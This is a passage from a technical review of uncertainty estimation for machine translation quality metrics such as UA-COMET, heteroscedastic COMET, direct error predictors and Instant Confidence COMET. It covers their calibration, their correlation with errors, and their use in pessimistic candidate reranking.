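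The interval widths can even vary at random. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which the true values follow a standard normal distribution. The model predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and draws its width at random regardless of the input. The stated probabilities are exactly right on average, but the widths carry no information. Subtracting such widths would be worse than subtracting a constant, because it would randomly reorder the candidates.

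Levi and colleagues propose sorting predictions by stated uncertainty, dividing them into groups, and comparing the stated and actual error in each group. They also measure how much the stated uncertainty varies, because an uncertainty that is the same for every prediction can also pass the grouped test.

UA-COMET's results show the same gap between calibration and ranking. The table covers direct assessments from the 2020 shared task (WMT20) and the MQM annotations that Google later added for two of the language pairs.

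| Language pair and ratings | Uncertainty correlation, dropout | Uncertainty correlation, ensemble | Calibration error, dropout | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, direct | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| English–Inuktitut, direct | 0.223 | 0.319 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| English–Czech, direct | 0.207 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| English–Polish, direct | 0.199 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
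| English–Japanese, direct | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| English–Russian, direct | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| Chinese–English, direct | 0.109 | 0.174 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| English–Chinese, direct | 0.064 | 0.477 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| English–Tamil, direct | 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| English–German, MQM | 0.409 | 0.336 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

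For English–Chinese, dropout and the ensemble have almost equal calibration errors (0.024 and 0.020), but their correlations are 0.064 and 0.477. For English–Tamil, dropout's coverage is off by only about two percentage points, but its interval widths are practically unrelated to the errors.

### How well the spread predicts the error

On direct assessments, the average uncertainty correlation over the nine language pairs is 0.16 for dropout and 0.21 for the ensemble. Almost all of the difference comes from English–Chinese, and without it both averages are 0.17. Glushkova and colleagues prefer dropout because the ensemble takes far more compute to train. In a tuning experiment on English–German, increasing the number of runs from 25 to 200 raised the correlation only from 0.200 to 0.210. The group's public code, deep-spin's *UA_COMET*, uses 30 runs by default.

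The correlations are higher on MQM ratings, even though the COMET model is the same one, trained on direct assessments. Glushkova and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of the MQM annotations. When the ratings are less noisy, a larger share of the measured error comes from the metric, and only that share can show up in the spread of its runs. Glushkova and colleagues also tested a version of COMET that predicts how much editing a translation needs, which is a less subjective quantity. With this version, the dropout correlation reached 0.475 for German–English but only 0.173 for English–Czech.

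On negative log-likelihood, neither method consistently beats a baseline that uses plain COMET scores and one fixed variance for all translations. For English–German direct assessments, the baseline reaches 1.337, dropout 1.330 and the ensemble 1.364. Dropout and the ensemble are each worse than the baseline in three of the nine language pairs.

Shrinking the COMET scores toward their mean would have improved the negative log-likelihood more than dropout did. Glushkova and colleagues rescale both the scores and the human ratings to a variance of 1. The mean squared error is then 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two. For English–German, r is 0.576, which gives an error of 0.85, matching the baseline's reported variance. Multiplying every score by r would lower the error to 1 − r², or 0.67, and the negative log-likelihood to about 1.22, an improvement of 0.12, compared with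 0.007 from dropout. For English–Chinese, the rescaled scores have a mean squared error of 1.34, so giving every translation the average rating would have been more accurate, with an error of 1.

Such uniform shrinkage would not improve the choice among candidates, but leaving it out may inflate the correlation between uncertainty and error. Without shrinkage, errors tend to be largest for extreme scores. If the runs also spread more widely for low-scoring translations, the spread will correlate with the error partly because both vary with the score. Subtracting a spread that depends only on the score, and grows as the score falls, cannot change any ranking, because it lowers the weaker candidate's score by more.

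The correlations also pool translations of different source sentences, whereas a penalty in best-of-N depends on differences between translations of the same sentence. The WMT20 data contain several systems' translations of each source, so the correlation could be calculated among translations of the same source, but the paper does not do this. *Test-time Adaptation for Machine Translation Evaluation by Uncertainty Minimization* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher correlation of 0.47 between dropout uncertainty and error, but it has the same limitation because it comes from one English–Russian system, with only one translation per source.

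Zhan and colleagues used the uncertainty to adjust the metric itself rather than to penalize candidates. Before scoring a system's output, their method changes a few of COMET's weights to reduce the spread of 30 dropout runs on that output. For three versions of COMET, this raised the average correlation with human rankings of systems from 59.0 to 60.2, from 59.2 to 66.1 and from 65.2 to 69.4 (on a scale up to 100). On English–German news, however, the correlation for the reference-free version fell from 71.2 to 62.8. Because the method deliberately reduces the spread, the spread that remains is a doubtful basis for a penalty on the same texts.

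### The effect of more references

A poor reference misleads COMET, and a second reference can correct the error. Glushkova and colleagues had three references for each English–German source sentence: A and B, by independent translators, and P, a paraphrase of A worded as differently as possible. They scored each candidate against every reference and averaged the scores within each run, which left 100 scores per candidate, as before.

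With one reference picked at random from the three, the correlation of the scores with MQM ratings was 0.402 and the average variance was 0.825. With all three, the correlation rose to 0.455 and the variance fell to 0.702, so the intervals narrowed as the scores became more accurate, as they should. But the uncertainty correlation hardly changed (0.355 and 0.351), so the extra references did not make it easier to identify the remaining errors. Reference A alone did nearly as well on accuracy (0.452) and better on uncertainty correlation (0.409), so combining references is mainly useful when nobody knows which one is best.

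Averaging over references within each run also leaves their disagreement out of σ, even though that disagreement could be a warning. If a candidate scores 0.9 against one reference and 0.3 against another, every run averages to about 0.6 and the spread across runs can still be small.

### Finding the worst translations by risk

The paper comes closest to conservative scoring in an experiment on detecting critical errors. A translation service might want a person to check the worst 2% of its output. Glushkova and colleagues simulated this with English–German translations and MQM annotations. They averaged three annotators' error points, divided by sentence length, and took the worst 2% of 5,049 test translations, about 100, as the targets. To imitate a setting without human references, they used the output of a separate translation model, Prism, as the reference.

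They then ranked the translations by plain COMET score, by the mean of the dropout runs, and by risk. The risk is the probability that quality lies below a threshold t,

P(quality ≤ t) = Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = −2, a translation with a mean of −1.0 and a σ of 0.8 has a risk of 11%, while one with a mean of −1.2 and a σ of 0.4 has a risk of only 2%. The first goes to the checker sooner although its mean score is better.

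Flagging every translation with a risk of at least 16% is the same as flagging those for which μ − σ is at or below t. Changing the risk limit changes k in the lower confidence bound μ − kσ. If the limit is above 50%, k is negative, and uncertainty makes a translation less likely to be flagged. This is sensible for a short list of near-certain failures, but it means that ranking by risk is not pessimistic throughout.

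Ranking by risk found more of the worst translations than either alternative for most list lengths. The advantage over plain COMET shrank as the share of translations counted as critical grew from 1% to 20%. The paper presents these results only as curves and for one language pair. The risk ranking also had an advantage because the researchers tuned t on validation data to maximize the number of errors found.

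Part of the task may also be recognizing difficult source sentences. At least five of the twenty worst translations listed in the paper are versions of one headline, "Vulnerable Dems air impeachment concerns to Pelosi", and several of them translate the verb "air" as the German noun for air. A high σ for every version of that headline would help the checker but would not help a system choose among the versions.

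These translations hadn't been selected for their high COMET scores, either. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, which is far above any threshold for critical errors. Suppose that candidate has a mean of 1.5 and the threshold t is again −2. With a σ of 0.8, which is typical for UA-COMET on English–German, its estimated risk is about 6 in a million. For the risk to reach even 5%, σ would have to be 2.1. The spread is unlikely to grow that much on unfamiliar text, since *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* found that both dropout and ensembles gave lower uncertainty on English–Russian TED talks than on news, the domain most familiar to COMET. Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, also found that most uncertainty methods for translation metrics produce intervals that are too narrow and often miss the human rating.

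## Translation metrics trained to predict their own error

UA-COMET infers uncertainty from the disagreement between runs or copies of a metric, and uses human ratings only at the end, to set two constants that rescale the variance. But every rated translation also shows how far the metric's score was off, so a network can learn to predict uncertainty much as it learns to predict quality. Zerva, Glushkova, Rei and Martins built four versions of COMET on this idea in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* and compared them with the dropout and ensemble methods of Glushkova and colleagues.

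### A variance learned alongside the score

COMET's standard training minimizes squared error, which treats all ratings as equally reliable. Heteroscedastic regression lets the noise differ from one translation to the next. The last layer of the network returns two numbers, a score μ and the logarithm of a variance σ², and training minimizes

(q* − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²,

where q* is the human rating. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood, one of the four measures applied to UA-COMET's intervals. If σ² were the same for every translation, it would reduce to squared error. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used the same loss for images. They point out that it needs no labels for the uncertainty, because the network learns the variance from its own errors on the ordinary labels.

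Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100. The table gives the loss at three predicted standard deviations, for a score that misses the rating by 5 points and for one that misses it by 20.

| Stated standard deviation | Loss for an error of 5 | Loss for an error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.82 | 50.69 |
| 5 | **2.11** | 9.61 |
| 20 | 3.03 | **3.50** |

The loss is lowest when the stated standard deviation equals the error. Over many similar translations, the best σ² is their average squared error.

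The predicted variance σ² also determines how much each rating influences the predicted score μ during training. The gradient that moves μ toward a rating has magnitude error/σ². Suppose the metric predicts a standard deviation of 5 for a sentence from a weather report and 20 for a joke, and its score is off by 10 points on both. The gradient is 10/25 = 0.4 for the weather report and 10/400 = 0.025 for the joke, so the joke has one-sixteenth as much influence. Under squared error, the two would have equal influence.

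Down-weighting is useful if raters disagree about jokes, since a single odd rating then has little effect. When Kendall and Gal used a version of this loss to train a network to estimate distances in photographs, the average relative error on one dataset fell from 0.167 to 0.149. The root mean square error, which depends more on the largest errors, stayed almost the same (3.92 and 3.93).

A large error can also mean that the network has not yet learned to judge a certain kind of text, but the loss treats this the same as noise. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) reports that regions of the data that the network fits badly at first therefore receive less and less weight, and training stops too early. It proposes multiplying each example's gradient by its predicted variance raised to a power β, with β = 0.5 as a good starting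 point. At that value, the joke in the example would count a quarter as much as the weather report.

This problem matters more for a metric that a system will later maximize. If the metric badly predicts the ratings of a few odd texts in the training data, such as copied source sentences, training can lower the loss by raising the predicted variance on those texts while leaving their scores wrong. A pessimistic score could still use that variance, but anyone who uses μ alone would have a worse metric than before.

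### The spread of the annotators' scores

Where several annotators have scored the same translation, their disagreement is a direct measurement of the noise. The second version of COMET learns to reproduce it. Let μ* be the mean of the annotators' scores and σ*² their variance. Training minimizes the KL divergence between a normal distribution with these two values and the one that the metric predicts,

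((μ* − μ)² + σ*²) / 2σ² + ½ log(σ²/σ*²) − ½.

The divergence is zero if the metric matches both the mean and the variance of the annotators' scores. If its predicted score is wrong, the variance that minimizes the divergence is σ² = σ*² + (μ* − μ)². For annotators who give 60, 75 and 90, the mean is 75 and the sample variance is 225. A metric that predicts 70 should therefore predict a variance of 250 (a standard deviation of 15.8), of which 225 comes from disagreement among the annotators. As σ*² shrinks toward zero, the formula for the divergence becomes the heteroscedastic loss, apart from a constant.

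Few translations have several annotators, so Zerva and colleagues could train this model only on the MQM annotations from WMT20. The model's variance is also the wrong quantity to subtract when choosing among candidates, because it is mostly rater noise.

Neither training objective measures the uncertainty that comes from what the metric has not learned. The third version of COMET tries to include it by running the heteroscedastic metric 100 times with dropout and adding the variance of the scores to the average predicted variance.

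### A second model for the first one's errors

Direct uncertainty prediction leaves the metric as it is and trains another network to predict how wrong it will be. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary COMET model on one set of rated translations.
2. Score a second set of rated translations that the model has not seen.
3. Record the error ε* = |score − human rating| for each of them.
4. Train a second COMET-like network to predict this error from the source, the candidate, the reference and the first model's score.

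The loss in the last step is

(ε*)² / 2ε² + ½ log ε²,

where ε is the predicted error. It is the heteroscedastic loss with the score already fixed. Zerva and colleagues also tried two squared-error losses, which worked almost as well.

The second set of translations has to be separate because a network's errors on its own training data are too small. An error predictor trained on those would underestimate the errors on new texts.

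*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method because ensembles and similar methods miss part of the uncertainty. A model can be wrong because it was trained on too little data, and then different copies of it tend to disagree. It can also be wrong because its architecture or training procedure keeps it from representing the truth. In that case all the copies make the same mistake, so their variance is small. Translation C, which five metrics scored at about 0.93 despite a serious error, is an example. An error predictor could learn to recognize it if the second set of ratings contains similar translations.

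For squared error, the argument of Lahlou and colleagues rests on a simple decomposition:

expected squared error = rater noise + (score − true average rating)².

A pessimistic score should penalize the part of the error that doesn't come from rater noise, so they subtract an estimate of that noise from the predicted error, with both squared. If the predicted error is 17 points and the raters' standard deviation is 15, then √(17² − 15²) = 8 points remain. Zerva and colleagues skip this subtraction, so their predictor estimates total uncertainty. The model trained on the annotators' disagreement could supply the noise estimate, at least for MQM ratings.

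### How well the predictions match the errors

The first experiment used direct assessments from WMT20 in 16 language pairs. All metrics were trained on ratings from 2017 to 2019. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, 80% of the 2020 data was used for calibration and the rest for testing. The error predictor was also trained on that 80%, which gave it an advantage because its training data included the metric's mistakes on other documents from the same shared task.

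In the second experiment, Zerva and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMT20 MQM annotations for English–German and Chinese–English, then tested them on WMT21 annotations for the same two pairs and English–Russian. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Uncertainty correlation, direct assessments | Uncertainty correlation, MQM | Correlation of the score with MQM ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
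| Ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 | **0.479** |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.177 | 0.307 | 0.445 |
| Heteroscedastic with dropout | **0.254** | **0.311** | 0.445 |
| KL divergence | – | 0.296 | 0.443 |
| Direct prediction | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.377 |

On MQM ratings, all four learned methods had clearly higher uncertainty correlations than dropout and the ensemble. They kept this advantage for English–Russian, even though they had no Russian MQM ratings to learn from. Heteroscedastic regression reached 0.308 on that pair and direct prediction 0.260, compared with 0.136 for dropout.

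The direct method's scores are less accurate because only its error predictor was fine-tuned on MQM data, not its underlying metric. Its uncertainty correlation is therefore computed on the errors of a weaker metric, and those errors may be easier or harder to predict.

The advantage on direct assessments is less general than it looks from the averages. For translations out of English, dropout had a higher correlation than plain heteroscedastic regression in five of seven language pairs. The average favours heteroscedastic regression because of English–Chinese, where its correlation was 0.728 and dropout's was only 0.083. Without that pair, the averages are 0.17 for heteroscedastic regression and 0.19 for dropout. For translations into English, heteroscedastic regression did better in seven of nine pairs, but its average correlation was only about 0.10.

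The learned methods also depend on the type of ratings they are trained on. When Zerva and colleagues tested on MQM without fine-tuning on it, the average correlation over the three language pairs was 0.10 for heteroscedastic regression and 0.12 for direct prediction, against 0.13 for dropout. It was only 0.03 for heteroscedastic regression with dropout, the best method in both main experiments. Training a predictor on COMET's disagreements with ordinary raters apparently does little to help it predict disagreements with professional annotators. A predictor used in a pessimistic score should therefore be trained on the type of rating that the system is supposed to improve.

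Results differed between two other metrics. With BLEURT, which reads the reference and the candidate but not the source, direct prediction had an uncertainty correlation of 0.374 on the direct assessments, while heteroscedastic regression (0.285) did no better than dropout (0.287). Zerva and colleagues suspect that noisy inputs are harder to recognize without the source. With UniTE, which does read the source, the correlations were 0.134 for heteroscedastic regression, 0.100 for direct prediction and 0.041 for dropout.

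The clearest practical advantage of metrics trained to predict their own error is that they need less computation. To score 200 candidates, dropout needs 20,000 runs of the network and an ensemble of five needs 1,000. Direct prediction needs 400 because it runs two models. Heteroscedastic regression and the KL version need only 200, the same as plain COMET.

### Recognizing a bad reference

A poor reference translation is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, so the heteroscedastic and KL models should be less certain when given one. The WMT21 data for English–German include four references per sentence, each with its own MQM rating. Zerva and colleagues paired the best and worst references for each sentence and kept the pairs whose ratings differed by at least 10 points, the equivalent of two major errors. They then scored the same candidate with both references and counted how often each method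 predicted lower uncertainty with the better one.

The heteroscedastic and KL models picked the better reference much more often than dropout, the ensemble or direct prediction. In one example, the candidate was identical to a flawless reference, yet dropout produced a higher uncertainty estimate with that reference than with a faulty one.

This ability would help someone decide which reference to trust or which sentences need a new one. It helps less with choosing among candidates, since they all share the same reference. Penalizing the higher variance would leave their order unchanged or, if the variance rises most for candidates worded differently from the reference, favour those that resemble the bad reference. This doesn't apply to quality estimation, which uses no references.

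### From news to TED talks

The most important test for a pessimistic score is whether the uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text. COMET's training ratings cover news, but WMT21 also had MQM annotations for translated TED talks. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the talks because their spoken style is quite different from news. Zerva and colleagues compared the average variance on news and TED talks.

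On the talks, direct prediction became less confident for English–Russian and English–German, but not for Chinese–English. Zerva and colleagues suggest that the noisier Chinese–English data may have obscured the effect, because their predictor estimates total uncertainty. Dropout became more confident in all three language pairs. For English–Russian, the ensemble also became more confident, while the heteroscedastic variance stayed about the same.

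The heteroscedastic variance would be expected to stay level, because the network has learned which kinds of training text have noisy ratings, but its loss does not train it to recognize text unlike any of them. When Kendall and Gal applied a network trained on one set of photographs to a different set, the average predicted noise variance also hardly changed (0.485 and 0.461).

However, their dropout variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, the opposite of what happened with COMET. So dropout can react to unfamiliar inputs, but it may not do so in a given network.

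As a penalty, these three kinds of behaviour lead to different choices. Suppose an ordinary translation scores 80 and a strange one scores 85, and each method assigns an uncertainty of 10 points to the ordinary translation. For the strange one, dropout gives 8 points, heteroscedastic regression 10 and direct prediction 14. After subtracting k times the uncertainty, the lead of the strange translation is

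- 5 + 2k with dropout,
- 5 with heteroscedastic regression,
- 5 − 4k with direct prediction.

With direct prediction, the ordinary translation wins once the penalty weight k exceeds 1.25. With heteroscedastic regression, no value of k makes a difference. With dropout, raising k increases the strange translation's lead, so an engineer who raises it to make the system more careful gets the opposite result.

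The experiment supports only limited conclusions, because COMET was more accurate on the TED talks than on news. For English–Russian, its mean squared error before MQM fine-tuning was 0.338 on news and 0.229 on the talks, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.340 to 0.436. The ensemble's correlation also rose, from 0.392 to 0.441. Dropout and the ensemble were therefore more confident on the talks, where the errors were smaller, while direct prediction estimated larger errors there. Less noisy ratings may explain some of the difference in accuracy, in which case epistemic uncertainty could still have been higher on the talks, but the data do not separate rating noise from epistemic uncertainty.

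The averages also depend on calibration. In a further test, Zerva and colleagues calibrated the variances on half of the TED ratings. For English–Russian, the average variance of direct prediction was then 0.300, down from 0.608 on news, and that of the ensemble was 0.346, up from 0.100. Because calibration fits the variances to the errors on the talks, these figures no longer show how a method behaves on unrated text, such as the unusual candidates a system may generate.

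Within the talks, the uncertainty correlation averaged over the three language pairs was 0.11 for dropout, 0.29 for the ensemble, 0.30 for direct prediction and 0.31 for heteroscedastic regression. The ensemble identified the less reliable scores among the talks almost as well as direct prediction did, even though it was overconfident about the talks as a whole. If all candidates are equally unfamiliar, the ranking of their uncertainties matters more for a penalty than the average level. The level matters when familiar and unfamiliar candidates compete, as they usually do once optimization starts to exploit a metric's weaknesses.

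### Newer metrics

The heteroscedastic loss and the separate error predictor can be used with any neural metric trained by regression, and several recent ones still use plain regression. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes a COMET baseline trained on squared error and improves it by giving the network either other translations of the same source or example ratings as extra input. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents Google's MetricX-25, which uses the Gemma 3 language model to predict a quality score and is trained first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM ratings.

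MetricX also deals with unfamiliar text more directly, by training on synthetic examples of typical failures, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source. A metric that has learned to give these a low score needs no uncertainty penalty for them. This method only covers failures that someone anticipated, whereas an uncertainty estimate might, in principle, cover others.

Some metrics already compute a usable measure of uncertainty but leave it out of their standard output. xCOMET marks errors in a translation as minor, major or critical, based on the probability of each label for each token. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) adds up these three probabilities to get a graded measure, which detected errors better than xCOMET's marks alone. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) presents a metric that predicts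 both a score and that score's expected error in one run.

### Optimizing against the error predictor

An error predictor is itself a learned model, trained on a limited set of rated translations. Subtracting its output from a metric's score gives another learned function of the text, and a system that maximizes this function will favour candidates whose quality the metric overestimates and whose error the predictor underestimates.

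The copied source sentence in the earlier example scores 85 but should score 20. If the error predictor was trained on copied sentences and the metric's large errors on them, the copy loses to an ordinary translation with a pessimistic score of 70. A predictor trained without copied sentences may well predict an error of 10 points, as for an ordinary sentence. The copy then gets a pessimistic score of 75 and beats the ordinary translation.

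With enough candidates, even a good error predictor will probably miss one that the metric badly overrates. Suppose the metric badly overrates one candidate in 100, independently of the others, and the predictor detects 95% of these cases. One candidate in 2,000 is then badly overrated and undetected. The chance of at least one such candidate is 5% among 100 candidates, compared with 63% without the predictor, but over 99% among 10,000. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because giving such an output a high reward makes similar outputs more probable.

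These figures assume that the predictor's misses are random. They are more likely to concentrate on certain kinds of text, especially because Zerva and colleagues initialize the error predictor with the metric's weights. If the metric's encoder represents a text badly, the error predictor will probably fail to flag it. Sharing the weights raised the uncertainty correlation on direct assessments only from 0.177 to 0.182, so little would be lost by not sharing them. An error predictor based on a different language model might share fewer of the metric's weaknesses, although both would still learn from similar ratings.

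The correlations in the paper provide little evidence about this danger because, as in the tests of UA-COMET, nobody had selected the translations for a high score, let alone for a low predicted error.

Lahlou and colleagues designed their method for learners that keep collecting data, and they retrain the error predictor as new points come in. They use each new point to measure the current model's error before adding it to that model's training data. In their experiments, the predictor needed features beyond the input to make reliable estimates, such as the variance of an ensemble and an estimate of the density of the training data around the point. A translation metric could follow the same procedure if people regularly rated the candidates with the highest pessimistic scores. The predictor would then learn from the texts whose errors it had underestimated, but each round of optimization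 would require new human ratings.

However, the correction would work only where the predictor underestimates the error. Lahlou and colleagues use uncertainty to guide exploration, so a learner that overestimates its error in some region collects data there and corrects the estimate. A pessimistic system avoids that region. If the predictor wrongly expects large errors on a good but unusual style of translation, the system rarely returns such translations, and nobody rates them unless the people running it deliberately include some low-scoring candidates in the sample.

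## Instant Confidence COMET: one-pass error estimates and reranking

Running a metric on hundreds of candidates per sentence takes a lot of computation, and dropout can multiply that by 100. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025) add an error estimate to COMET with almost no extra computation. They also use a related estimate to find the best of many candidates with about half the usual computation. Their models do not use reference translations.

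### One network with two outputs

Instant Confidence COMET returns two numbers from its last layer, a score ŷ and a predicted error ê. If y is the human rating, training minimizes

(y − ŷ)² + β(|y − ŷ| − ê)²,

where β sets the weight of the error prediction. The added term moves ê toward the distance between the score and the rating. Over many similar translations, the best ê is the average of that distance.

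The gradient of the added term passes through ê but not ŷ. Suppose the rating is 70, the score 80 and the predicted error 15. The squared error pushes the score down toward 70. But the added term would shrink if the actual error grew from 10 to 15, so a gradient through ŷ would push the score up toward 85. With β = 1, this would cancel half of the downward push. Because both outputs share an encoder, learning to predict errors can still affect the scores.

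Unlike heteroscedastic regression, this loss does not give a rating less weight when the predicted error is large, so the network cannot reduce the penalty for an inaccurate score by predicting a large error.

Zouhar and colleagues describe ê as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but it is trained to predict the distance from a human rating, which includes the noise in that rating. It therefore estimates total uncertainty, as direct prediction does.

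The name of the released model's output can also mislead. Zouhar explains in *COMET-instant-confidence* that the values called "confidences" are estimated absolute errors, so a higher value means a less reliable score. In Zouhar's example, one translation scores 88.56 with an estimated error of 9.74, and another scores 72.71 with an estimated error of 15.63.

### The comparison under equal conditions

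Zouhar and colleagues trained their models on human ratings from WMT 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 116,000 segments from WMT 2023, covering eight language pairs. They also used the same data to rebuild dropout and direct prediction, in which a second model predicts the first one's error. The table gives compute relative to one run of plain COMET.

| Method | Cost | Correlation of the score with human ratings | Uncertainty correlation |
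|---|---|---|---|
| Plain COMET | 1× | 0.327 | – |
| Instant confidence, β = 0.75 | 1× | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Direct prediction without the first model's score | 2× | 0.327 | 0.135 |
| Direct prediction with that score | 2× | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 10× | 0.262 | 0.301 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 100× | 0.281 | **0.333** |
| Plain score, uncertainty from 100 dropout runs | 100× | 0.327 | 0.134 |

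Instant confidence scores translations as well as plain COMET and estimates uncertainty as well as the better version of direct prediction, with half the computation that version needs. Its small lead over direct prediction (0.228 against 0.216) means little, because each result comes from a single trained model.

The same caution applies to the choice of β. The five settings in Zouhar and colleagues' results show no clear trade-off between the two correlations, although they describe β as a way to trade one for the other. Raising β from 0.75 to 1.5 lowered the uncertainty correlation from 0.228 to 0.200 and hardly changed the correlation with human ratings (0.326 and 0.325).

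Dropout has the highest uncertainty correlation, but it also makes the scores worse. Plain COMET accounts for 10.7% of the variation in human ratings (the squared correlation), while the average of 100 dropout runs accounts for 7.9%. A system that ranks candidates by the dropout average therefore starts from a weaker metric. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a worse metric's errors may be easier to predict, so the uncertainty and score correlations may not be independent.

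### Why a clean score and dropout uncertainty don't fit together

The uncertainty correlation falls from 0.333 to 0.134 when COMET is run once without dropout to get a good score and 100 times with dropout to get a good uncertainty estimate. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the fall to the discrepancy between the score and the uncertainty measure.

A likely mechanism is that dropout causes some of the errors it is used to predict. Suppose a translation deserves 78 and plain COMET gives it 80. With random units switched off, the scores range from 40 to 80 and average 60. The wide spread correctly indicates a large error in the average, which is off by 18 points, but the plain score is off by only 2. If this happens often, a good part of the 0.333 reflects errors that dropout itself introduces. A pessimistic score that subtracts dropout uncertainty from the plain score would then penalize translations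 for errors that the plain score does not contain.

UA-COMET avoids the mismatch by using the average of the dropout runs as its score, but its uncertainty correlations could include some of the error that dropout itself introduces.

In direct prediction, adding the first model's score to the error predictor's inputs raised the predictor's correlation from 0.135 to 0.216. The predictor may be estimating the translation's quality separately and comparing that estimate with the score, which would help a pessimistic system. Or low scores may simply tend to have larger errors, which would not help to choose between candidates. The comparison doesn't include a predictor given only the score, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

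Another experiment suggests caution about all such correlations. Zouhar and colleagues trained a prototype, Partial COMET, to predict the rating of a whole translation from its beginning. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.210 when it was given only about the first quarter of a translation, compared with 0.318 when it was given the whole translation. The researchers suggest that raters may pay too much attention to the beginning or that the metric picks up spurious cues. Some of those cues, such as a difficult source sentence, would be the same for every candidate translation.

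The main comparison omits heteroscedastic regression, the strongest single-run method in the tests by Zerva and colleagues. When Zouhar and colleagues tried to reproduce it with a newer version of the COMET code, its correlations were only 0.247 with human ratings and 0.206 with the true error. They regard this as a failure to reproduce the method rather than evidence against it.

All these figures come from the February 2025 version of *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*. The abstract of the version published in March 2026 repeats the claim that the methods halve the computation. That version also uses the error estimates to decide which translations a person, rather than COMET, should score.

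### Scores from the early layers

COMET's encoder has 24 layers. Plain COMET produces a score only after the last layer, while Early-Exit COMET produces a score after every layer. Its training loss sums the squared errors of these scores against the human rating, and all layers share the same regression head.

At each layer, the head's second output is also trained on a new target, the distance between the current score and the last layer's score. Zouhar and colleagues call the predicted distance self-confidence. It is meant to show whether more computation would change the score, not how far the score is from a human rating.

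In an example from Zouhar's *COMET-instant-self-confidence*, a translation scores 75.60 at layer 5, with a predicted error of 10.48. At layer 12 the score is 86.60 and the predicted error is 3.52. The final score is 85.74, so the actual error at layer 5 is 10.14, close to the prediction. At the last layer the model still predicts an error of 0.83, although the true error there is zero by definition, because error is measured against the model's final score and not against human ratings.

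Training every layer made the early scores much better predictors of the final score. At layer 5, their correlation with the final score was 0.65, compared with 0.28 when Zouhar and colleagues applied plain COMET's head to its own fifth layer. At layer 13, the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.53. However, the final score's correlation with human ratings fell slightly, from 0.327 to 0.309. A version with a separate head for each layer reached 0.325, but its early scores predicted the final score less well, with a correlation of 0.56 at layer 5.

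The simplest use of the predicted error is to stop as soon as it drops below a threshold. With half the computation, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.309 to 0.292.

### Searching with an upper confidence bound

Reranking offers a larger saving, because most candidates never need an accurate score. The algorithm that Zouhar and colleagues use treats each candidate as an option whose value it can learn more about by paying for another layer:

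1. Run the first layer on every candidate, which gives each a rough score and a predicted error.
2. Multiply each predicted error by √(π/2), or about 1.25. For a normal distribution, this turns an average absolute error into a standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the upper confidence bound, score + γσ, for each candidate. Most experiments use γ = 1.
4. Run one more layer on the candidate with the highest bound, and update its score and σ.
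5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, leaving out candidates that have already been through all 24 layers.
6. Return the candidate with the highest current score, ignoring σ.

Suppose that after a few layers candidate P scores 78 with a σ of 2, Q scores 74 with a σ of 8, and R scores 60 with a σ of 6. Their upper bounds (score plus σ) are 80, 82 and 66. Q gets the next layer even though P has the higher score, because Q could still be better. If that layer moves Q to 75 with a σ of 3, its bound falls to 78 and P is next. R gets no more computation unless the bounds of both P and Q drop below 66.

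The experiment used 2,000 source sentences per language pair, with 200 candidates per sentence from the translation model NLLB. Fully scoring all the candidates takes 200 × 24 = 4,800 layer computations per sentence. The baseline has the same compute budget as the method being tested, and it fully scores a random subset of candidates and returns the best one. The table shows the results for sampled candidates, for which fully scoring all 200 gives an average COMET score of about 79.11.

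| Share of full computation | Average score, upper bound | Average score, random subset | Best candidate found, upper bound | Best candidate found, random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77.87 | **77.99** | **32.1%** | 15.1% |
| 35% | **78.61** | 78.58 | **44.3%** | 35.8% |
| 55% | **79.04** | 78.84 | **71.7%** | 55.9% |
| 75% | **79.11** | 78.98 | **92.7%** | 75.4% |

At 55% of the computation, the upper-bound search loses 0.07 points and the random subset 0.27. For candidates from beam search, the losses are 0.10 and 0.41. The claim that the method nearly halves the computation is fair, but even the random subset loses less than half a point. Zouhar and colleagues also tried scoring only the candidates with the highest probability under the translation model. This usually gave a lower average score than the random subset, perhaps because those candidates were too similar to one another.

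With only 15% of the computation, the upper-bound search finds the best candidate twice as often as the random-subset baseline, but its average score is lower. This may be because the baseline returns only fully scored candidates, while the upper-bound search might return one that has passed through only a few layers and whose estimated score is too high.

### Faster optimization of the same metric

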